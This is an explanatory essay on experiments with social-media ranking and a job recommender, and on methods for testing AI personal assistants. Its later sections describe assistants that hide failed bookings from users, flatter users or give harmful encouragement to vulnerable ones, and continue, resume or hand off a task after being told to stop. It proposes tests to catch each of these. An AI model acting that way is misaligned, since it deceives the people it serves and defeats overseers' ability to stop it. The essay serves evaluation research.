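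Three of the five algorithms came from a competition among researchers, and Stray and colleagues chose the other two, both versions of "bridging".

- Bridging moves up posts and comments that a classifier rates highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Bridging without toxicity does the same, and also moves down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- Challenging stereotypes, from the competition, replaces political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
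- Diverse approval, from the competition, replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Added news, from the competition, inserts posts from 95 reliable news sources across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

The polarisation score combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends who support it. The experience score combines people's reports about the previous two weeks, such as whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly. In the table, these scores and well-being are in standard deviations (SD), and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

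| Algorithm | Polarisation | Experience | Well-being | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Bridging without toxicity | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
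| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD and reported experience worsened by 0.038 SD. Well-being did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to make even a benefit of 0.04 SD unlikely. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 points, from an average of 40 on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation, but the 1.5-point estimate narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and it isn't clear that they would have asked for that.

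The paper's main finding on engagement is that the algorithms reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. These figures almost exactly match the separate results for the two bridging algorithms, so they may not describe all five. A simple average of the results for all five gives an increase on X of only about 0.13 minutes. Either way, people spent a few minutes a day on each site, so the algorithms did not drive them away. But the surveys did not ask how long people wanted to stay, so the changes in time can't show whether a feed served them better or worse.

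Adding news reduced polarisation the most, but it also worsened users' reported experience the most. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team may not have tested the algorithms enough with users beforehand, or that news about the other side is simply depressing. An operator that cared only about polarisation might choose this algorithm anyway, but one that also counted users' reports would probably choose bridging without toxicity, which reduced polarisation about as much with no clear loss in experience.

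The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such an algorithm, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and gave creators no reason to post differently. Three of the algorithms started only in October, about three months before the final survey in January. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, although drop-out was similar in all groups.

Piccardi and colleagues had earlier run a shorter experiment with the same kind of extension, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) and published in *Science* in 2025. They argued that feeds polarise people through particular posts, so reordering by date or source is too blunt a remedy. This may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which showed posts in order of time or reduced posts from like-minded sources, did not reduce polarisation.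 Their system used a language model to find the most hostile political posts on X and move them down. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* gives the sample as 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After ten days, the gap in warmth between the parties had fallen by 2.1 points, according to Stray and colleagues. That is close to the Challenge's 1.5, which makes both results more believable.

Another team built its own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. According to Northwestern University (2026), 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans spent eight weeks around the 2024 election using an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed designed to show less extreme content. The engagement feed showed more political content and made people worse at judging what other users considered normal. People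 had a good experience with the other two feeds, but their own behaviour on the site did not change. According to an unofficial summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the chronological feed after the election, and the diversified extremity feed did not significantly change animosity between the parties.

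A feed can contain less outrage without becoming less enjoyable. It is less certain that reducing outrage makes people less hostile, since the Challenge's effect was tiny and the Bluesky experiment apparently found none.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether users drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The closest evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. This shows that a feed can change people's opinions within two months, but it doesn't show that the new opinions were easier to serve.

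### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

Job seekers may click on jobs they have no chance of getting, and they may get jobs they don't much like. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the French public employment service on a recommender that takes both problems into account.

In their model, applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant, so a job is worth applying for only if it is attractive enough given the chance of success. Let Δ be how far a job's appeal exceeds that threshold, p the chance that an application succeeds, and σ the spread of personal tastes that the system can't predict. The expected benefit of showing someone the job is then proportional to

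Γ = p · σ · ln(1 + exp(Δ/σ))

The same model links Δ to the probability pₐ that she applies. Substituting this and setting σ to 1 gives

Γ = −p · ln(1 − pₐ)

The system therefore needs to predict only how likely she is to apply and how likely she is to be hired if she does. An example with invented numbers shows why it needs both.

| Job | Chance she applies | Chance of success if she applies | Overall chance of being hired | Γ |
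|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | 0.032 |
| Good match | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 0.069 |
| Dull but safe job | 15% | 36% | 5.4% | 0.059 |

A recommender that predicts applications would put the dream job first, and one that predicts hires would put the dull job first. Γ favours the good match because it counts both her overall chance of being hired and how much she would gain from the job. Her greater readiness to apply suggests that she would gain more.

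Bied and colleagues ran two randomised experiments. The first compared two existing recommenders, one based on job seekers' stated criteria and one trained to predict hires, along with combinations of the two. Job seekers responded better to the combinations. The second experiment added a recommender that used predicted applications and another that approximated Γ. Both did substantially better than the original two, especially in clicks and applications. Bied and colleagues then used the results to estimate their model and scored every recommender by the benefit the model implied. The recommender that approximated Γ came close to the best possible ranking, and the one that used predicted applications scored only slightly lower.

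This is probably the closest thing to a field test of an assistance objective, because the recommender optimizes an estimate of what each person would gain. The result also suggests that ranking by behaviour can come close to ranking by welfare. But the estimate depends on a user model in which people know their chances and apply whenever it is worthwhile. The estimate would be wrong for someone who applies for everything in a panic or who underestimates herself. The welfare score also does not include how people felt about their jobs a year later.

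The model also leaves out competition between job seekers. If the service recommends the good match to several hundred people, the chance of success will no longer be 10%. There is also no reason to expect such a small gap between behaviour and welfare in a video feed, because watching the next video doesn't take the effort and thought that applying for a job does.

### The experiment that is missing

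In the experiments on politics, researchers decided what a better feed would contain, such as less hostility or more news, and applied the same rule to everyone in a group, whether they enjoyed fierce arguments or were trying to avoid politics. These experiments show that designers can improve a feed by their own standard, often without reducing use much. They don't test whether a system can work out what each user wants and act on it. The stated-preference timeline was based on each person's answers, but it only rearranged tweets that person had already rated.

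A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups:

- one with the platform's current ranker;
- one with the current ranker plus fixed rules chosen by designers, such as less hostility and a pause after an hour;
- one with an assistance system that keeps a belief about each person, updates it from her choices, answers and instructions, and can ask questions or suggest that she stop;
- one with the same assistance system, asking the same questions, but acting on the average belief about all users.

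Comparing the two assistance systems would show whether learning about each person helps. Without that comparison, any improvement could have come from the questions, the suggested breaks or a generally better choice of posts.

The trial should last at least six months. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. Some effects take longer to appear. Facebook, for example, saw lower activity two years after it removed quality measures from some people's ranking. A platform could keep a small part of each group in the trial for two years.

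The main outcomes would be next-day judgements of pairs of items, minutes inside and outside the limits people set, and choices from an unpersonalised list. The next-day questions must differ from any that the system learns from. Some of the items should be random, because a feed could otherwise do well by never showing anything that would test it. At the end, participants could try each feed for a week without knowing which was which, and then choose one to keep. That choice would be fairly close to a considered preference, because they would make it deliberately and after experiencing the alternatives. Surveys of well-being and polarisation would help detect harm that the other measures miss.

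Judging by the precision of the Challenge's experience scores, a trial with 1,400 people in each group could reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 SD between two groups, which is roughly how much added news worsened people's reported experience. The researchers should publish their outcome measures and planned analysis in advance, as *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) did for that experiment. Such plans can be optimistic about how many people will finish. That registration allowed for as many as 12,000 people at the end, more than three times the number who answered the final survey.

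Several results would count against the approach. If the assistance system did no better on next-day judgements than the version with an average belief, and the trial was precise enough to rule out a gain of 0.06 SD, operators would do better to look for good general rules. If people cut the time they wanted to spend as much as the time they didn't, the feed would merely have become less attractive. If their tastes drifted towards easy content as much as with the current ranker, the system would have failed to protect them from a change it may have had an incentive to cause. The most damaging result would be if users' answers improved only on the questions the system had trained on, because the system would then have learned to win approval.

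Defenders of the approach could blame any of these failures on a poor user model. To prevent this, the researchers should first check whether their user model predicts the next-day judgements of people it was not trained on, and start the trial only if it predicts them better than predicted engagement does. If no user model passed, the objective would remain untested, but operators would have a good practical reason not to adopt it.

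### Who could run it

A platform is best placed to run this experiment. It can change the feed on phones as well as computers, choose from every available post, and continue for years. It could also change the ranking for whole communities, which would give creators a reason to respond. But a company has a financial interest in the result, and might choose questions likely to favour it or withhold unfavourable findings. Outside researchers would need to agree beforehand which outcomes to measure, and to receive the raw data whatever the results.

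A browser extension doesn't need the platform's permission, but it is expensive and records only part of what people do. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or at least $43 for each person in the final sample. At that price, recruiting the 5,600 people in the proposed trial would cost about $240,000, excluding engineering. The larger problem is that most people use social media mainly on their phones. An assistance system that observed only their laptop use would base its estimates on a small and probably unusual part of their behaviour. An extension also has no access to the posts that the platform considered and rejected, although researchers can add posts from their own collection.

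On an open network such as Bluesky, researchers can write the whole ranking algorithm themselves. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, found that 18,352 users had created 39,639 feeds. The average feed had only two likes, so researchers would still have to recruit people to use theirs. Some members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system for Bluesky and related apps, which could make the four feeds cheaper to build. Bluesky's users are not typical of people who spend their evenings watching short videos, and participants could easily switch to another feed, which would make the comparison less reliable.

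Still, an open network looks like the best place to start, because researchers could test a system that asks users questions, maintains beliefs about their preferences and suggests that they stop, without asking a company to risk its income. If this system did better there than the version with an average belief, a large platform would need to repeat the trial with whole communities, because a few thousand volunteers are too few to change what creators make.

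## Evidence that a personal assistant serves its user

The simplest ways to judge an assistant are to check whether it completed the task and to ask the user whether she is satisfied, but both can mislead. An assistant that guesses that she means her usual restaurant will sometimes be right, and will then pass a test of task success without having understood her. If it tells her that a failed booking went through, she may give it a high rating.

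People's judgments and automatic checks can also disagree. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles flight bookings and shop orders. The assistant passes if a program finds the company's database in exactly the right state afterwards. People judged 67% of the passing conversations successful, and 71% of the failing ones. Some of the failures were probably marked too strictly, because the assistant had solved the problem in another acceptable way. In others, the customer may have believed a claim that the database contradicted. A tester who doesn't know how many failures were of each kind can't use either measure to correct the other.

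### Finding the task and knowing how sure to be

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether an assistant has identified what the user wants and whether it is appropriately confident, which a success score combines. A language model rewrites a complete task, such as buying a particular toy excavator for children over three, as a vaguer request, the vaguest version being "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant questions a simulated user for up to 15 turns and says when it is ready to act, but never carries out the task. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, including the real one.

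The program also reads a belief b over the candidates from the probabilities the model gives to each answer, and measures its uncertainty as

H = −Σ b(x) · ln b(x) / ln 15, summed over the candidates x

This is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all 15 candidates seem equally likely. Two equally likely candidates give 0.26. Combining uncertainty with correctness gives four outcomes:

| | Confident | Uncertain |
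|---|---|---|
| Right task | Confidently correct | Lucky |
| Wrong task | Confidently wrong | Honestly uncertain |

A test of task success scores the two outcomes in the top row as equally good and the two in the bottom row as equally bad. But an honestly uncertain assistant has a reason to ask another question or wait before making the restaurant booking, while a confidently wrong one will go ahead with it.

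On average, fourteen models identified the task behind the vaguest requests 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding, compared with 7% for guessing. A mid-sized Qwen model did best in shopping, at 54%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in professional work, at 40%, and in coding, at 61%. With the most detailed requests, the averages rose to 88% in professional work and 78% in coding but only 28% in shopping, probably because the shopping candidates were similar products from one Amazon search.

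Only five of the models supplied the probabilities needed to measure confidence. Their results on the vaguest coding requests were:

| Model | Confidently correct | Confidently wrong | Lucky | Honestly uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.7% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.4% | 17.9% | 11.9% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 4.7% | 16.5% | 2.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1% | 48.2% | 10.6% | 34.1% |
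| GPT-5.4 | 9.4% | 30.6% | 15.3% | 44.7% |

The larger Qwen model was right about 60% of the time when confident and 22% when uncertain. GPT-5.4 was right about a quarter of the time either way, so an assistant built on it could not use this measure of confidence to decide when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini was right less often when confident (13%) than when uncertain (24%), although with only about 85 conversations per model, the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's confidence was more informative on the professional tasks, where it was right 30% of the time when confident and 15% when uncertain.

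The GPT-5.4 models usually stopped asking questions after one to three turns, although their instructions were to continue until they were confident. In shopping, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on a standard test with complete requests, so lack of skill at the task was not the main problem.

Dai and colleagues also put 50 people in the assistant's place, using five products and the most detailed requests. The participants identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for a typical one, though their lead over the best model is within the margin of error. On a combined score that gives credit for near misses and deducts a little for each turn, they did worse than every model, perhaps because they had little reason to rank the other 14 products carefully. When the researchers gave the models the conversations that people had conducted,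 the typical model picked the right product 49.5% of the time, so its weakness was mainly in asking questions rather than interpreting the answers.

Calibration seems easier to improve than accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised the smallest Qwen model's success rate in shopping only from 15% to 24%, but cut the share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong from 53% to 19%. When the model was confident, it was right 17% of the time before training and 47% after.

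Dai and colleagues divided the conversations at the median level of uncertainty, so about half would count as "confident" even if every model were very unsure. They also ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and stronger models have appeared since. The percentages may therefore be out of date, but the four outcomes would be just as useful for testing a newer model.

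### What a simulated user makes possible

All of these figures except the scores on complete requests depend on a simulated user. This includes the human comparison, in which people questioned a simulated shopper. With a simulated user, the tester has a written copy of θ, which the assistant is supposed to infer, and can score the result against it. The tester can also test two assistants on the same user, repeat a conversation a thousand times, or, without harming anyone, see what happens when an assistant encourages a drug user.

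A simulated user is a user model, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the one inside the assistant. Dai and colleagues list what theirs leaves out, including real uncertainty about the task, changing preferences, contradiction, distraction, frustration and withholding information for privacy. They tried to make the simulated shopper work out what she wants gradually by having a second model update her intent after each exchange. Without that step, GPT-5.4's combined score rose from about 1.0 to 1.22, so the assistant's score depends heavily on how quickly the shopper is designed to make up her mind. She also can't change her mind about what she wants, because she always moves towards the product the researchers picked.

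Some kinds of inattention are easier to simulate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested its method, REVOIR, with a simulated user who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still scored highest or within 0.004 of the highest. It also held up when the share of such replies rose as high as 90%, while assistants that decided for themselves when to ask did worse. But a distracted person may also say "yes" to a question she hasn't read, and a wrong answer is much more likely to mislead an assistant than an obvious non-answer.

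Reluctance to correct mistakes can reverse a result. In the restaurant example with free cancellation, booking at once was worth 9.4 and asking first was worth 9. That assumed the user would always catch a wrong booking and get the right one. Suppose she catches it with probability q, and otherwise loses the dinner as well as the 2 that a wrong booking costs. Booking at once is then worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (8q − 2(1 − q)) = 6.4 + 3q

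which is less than 9 unless she catches about 87% of mistakes. A simulated user who reliably objects would make an assistant that acts first look better than it is for someone who doesn't read confirmations.

### How closely simulators match people

Zhou and colleagues had people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o's messages were polite 49% of the time and short 1% of the time, compared with 15% and 29% for people. People gave their details a little at a time and complained when things went wrong, while simulators tended to give more information at the start and politely suggest another approach when something failed.

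The best simulator scored 76 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, stronger models were not reliably better simulators, which fits a 2025 finding by Naous and colleagues that Zhou and colleagues cite. In a small trial, telling a simulator how real customers behave made some of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its index score from 70.9 to 64.6.

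An assistant's test results can also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Success rates varied by up to nine percentage points between simulators. Tests with simulated users understated the assistant's success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an operator that relied on simulation could miss that its assistant serves those speakers badly.

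Dai and colleagues' simulator appears to do better. With 75 people who each had a past Amazon purchase in mind, three assistants identified the product 40.9% of the time on average, compared with 42.0% with matching simulated users. But GPT-5.4 succeeded 50% of the time with people and 37% with simulated users, a difference that could be chance with so few people. GPT-5.4 also took ten or more turns in this comparison, far more than in the main test. Because these people already knew what they had bought, the comparison can't validate the simulator on the vaguest requests, where the models did worst.

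Nine people read REVOIR's conversations and checked its simulated user's decisions about whether answers were satisfactory. They agreed with 72 of the 89 decisions, but they were satisfied with the answer in 74 cases, so a simulator that accepted everything would have matched them slightly more often. They endorsed 64 of its 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the ten disputed rejections, the answer looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, so the simulator was probably right and the readers had missed the error. This is a small example of approval failing as a measure even when the judges have been told what the user wanted. The readers also compared 96 pairs of answers. They saw no difference in 39 pairs and agreed with the automatic quality score in 41 of the other 57.

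A simulator can be useful without resembling people in every way. Suh and colleagues trained a simulator on real users' messages, and people preferred the assistant trained with it. That simulator was based on UserLM, a version of which scored only 62 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Imitating how people chat is evidently a different skill from following a customer's detailed brief. Suh and colleagues also found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator based on real messages, whereas the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the others. An assistant that does well only with the simulator it trained with has probably learned that simulator's quirks, and testing it with other simulators is an easy way to check.

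Simulators are therefore good for finding faults. An assistant that hides an error from a simulated user is worrying even if that user is unrealistic. A good result still needs to be confirmed with real people, for which Zhou and colleagues suggest a smaller set of tasks covering each field and level of difficulty.

### Tasks on which approval and benefit part

To test whether an assistant serves its user, a tester needs tasks where the most pleasing answer is not the most useful one. For example, the tester could give the assistant 200 bookings to make, cause half of them to fail, and let the user see the error message in half of the failures. The tester can then check the log to see what happened instead of relying on the assistant's account.

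The assistant fails the test if it reports errors less often when the user can't see them. If it mentions 49 of 50 visible errors but only 35 of 50 hidden ones, it is responding to the risk of discovery. A second version of the test would compare ratings and correct bookings across two releases of the same assistant. If ratings rise while correct bookings stay the same or fall, the operator has improved the assistant's manner to the user's detriment.

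The test also has to include different kinds of users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave harmful encouragement to the 2% of simulated users who welcomed it and behaved well with everyone else. A random sample of 100 people would include two such users on average, and none 13% of the time. Testers should deliberately include people who seem lonely, dependent or easily persuaded, and report their results separately. These users should be simulated, at least at first, because it would be unethical to expose vulnerable people to an assistant that might exploit them.

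### Whether stated confidence means anything

Before it acts, the assistant could state what it thinks the user wants and how likely that is to be right. The tester then compares these statements with what the user actually wanted. If the assistant says it is 90% sure on each of 200 requests and is right on 150 of them, it fails the test, because chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 90% and 75%.

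Besides being well calibrated, an assistant's confidence should be clearly higher on the requests it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An assistant that identifies 32% of tasks and says "32%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help it decide which requests to ask about. An assistant's actions also have to follow from its stated confidence. If it says it is 60% sure of a restaurant and then pays a large non-refundable deposit there, it has failed even if the restaurant turns out to be the right one.

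This is harder to score with real users, because there is no written copy of θ. Participants could write down what they want before the conversation and keep it from the assistant, but that would miss anything they discover during the conversation, such as an early meeting that clashes with the school run. So at the end they should also choose among several finished results, without knowing which one the assistant predicted they would prefer.

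### Whether it stops when told

The tester interrupts the assistant at a random point with an instruction to stop or to do less, such as "draft the replies but don't send them" or "leave next week's meetings alone". The tester then checks the log to see what the assistant did after the instruction. The assistant may be unable to stop a message already on its way, but any new action outside the revised limits counts as a failure.

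In the off-switch analysis, a machine has least reason to defer when it is almost certain that it knows best. The tester should therefore interrupt the assistant both early, when it is still unsure, and late, when it has nearly finished a task that seems to be going well. An assistant that stops promptly when interrupted early but completes the last step when interrupted late would fail the test, and averaging the results over all interruptions could hide that failure. The tester should also check that the assistant doesn't resume the task later or hand it to another program.

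Even a perfect result needs many trials, because after 300 interruptions without a violation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That rate might be acceptable for drafting emails but not for making payments, where the operator should also enforce the stop outside the model.

### What users think weeks later

Some harms take time to appear. A user may be pleased that the assistant declined an invitation, then find out a month later that she lost a friend because of it. Testers could pick a random sample of the assistant's actions from four weeks earlier, tell the user what followed from each, and ask whether she would want the assistant to do the same again. The sample must be random because the actions she remembers will mostly be those that went very well or very badly.

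Users' endorsements of an assistant's decisions should be compared with how often people endorse their own. An 85% endorsement rate is impressive if users endorse 80% of their own decisions, but worrying if they endorse 95%. A control group that handles its own email and calendar, and reviews its decisions in the same way, would provide this baseline. The assistant fails if users rate its actions highly on the day but, a month later, endorse them less often than the control group endorses its own. Users should also state their aims at the start, because an assistant could raise its endorsement rate by changing what they want.

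To find out whether people lose skills, testers would have them do some of the work unaided before and after several months with the assistant. A decline relative to the control group counts as a failure only for skills the user wanted to keep. Someone who has always hated writing invoices may be happy to forget how, but a student who asked for help with programming probably wants to be able to program.

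In a study by Teo and colleagues, AI teachers stepped in earlier and more often than human teachers. Teo and colleagues cite research from 2024 to 2026 suggesting that AI assistance can improve immediate performance while harming engagement, motivation and learning. They point out that this research has mainly measured outcomes, so it provides less evidence about which kinds of help cause the harm. An operator needs that evidence because an assistant that waits and gives hints might preserve skills that would erode if it supplied full answers.

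### From short sessions to daily life

The tests of assistants with human participants described so far were short. Participants wrote texts such as blog posts, played customers with somebody else's problem, described products they had already bought, or built houses from a plan on a screen. These studies can show whether an assistant understands a request, but the participants did not have to live with the consequences of what it did.

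Memory and initiative, which would make a personal assistant more than a chatbot, are also hard to judge in a single session. An assistant with memory should ask fewer questions, but it may keep acting on something the user wanted in March and no longer wants in June. An assistant with initiative acts without being asked, which might save the user from missing a deadline or might fill her week with meetings she would have refused. A field trial could randomly assign equal numbers of participants to assistants with memory, initiative, both or neither. This would measure each feature's effect and show whether the two are riskier together. The combination can do more damage than either feature alone, because the assistant may act unasked on an outdated memory.

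If each person in the trial gave one overall verdict, and 80% endorsed the assistant without a feature, detecting a rise to 85% would take about 900 people with the feature and 900 without it. The same 1,800 people could be used to test both features, though detecting how the two interact would take many more. Asking each person about many separate actions would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

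### Who can run the tests

| Test | What an outsider can do | What needs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Approval against benefit | Stage tasks with hidden errors in test accounts | Finding out whether ratings shaped the model, and how it treats small groups of real users |
| Confidence | Ask for a stated probability on requests with known answers | The model's internal probabilities, and results on real requests |
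| Stopping | Interrupt the assistant in test accounts and check what changed | Logs of real stop commands and everything the assistant did afterwards |
| Delayed outcomes | Follow volunteers who share their records and take unaided tests | Randomly assigning features to ordinary users and following them for months |

Outsiders can therefore begin work on all four. The first and third are the easiest, because a test account, a planted error and a record of the assistant's actions are enough to expose a serious failure. Dai and colleagues had difficulty getting probabilities from nine of their 14 models, which suggests that outsiders studying confidence would mostly have to rely on what the assistant states. Delayed outcomes are the hardest. Volunteers willing to let researchers read their email are unusual, and the operator may replace the model halfway through the study. OpenAI released a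 flattering update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days, so a researcher comparing users' views in early April and late May 2025 would have been measuring more than one assistant. At a minimum, the operator would have to keep one version unchanged for the length of the trial.
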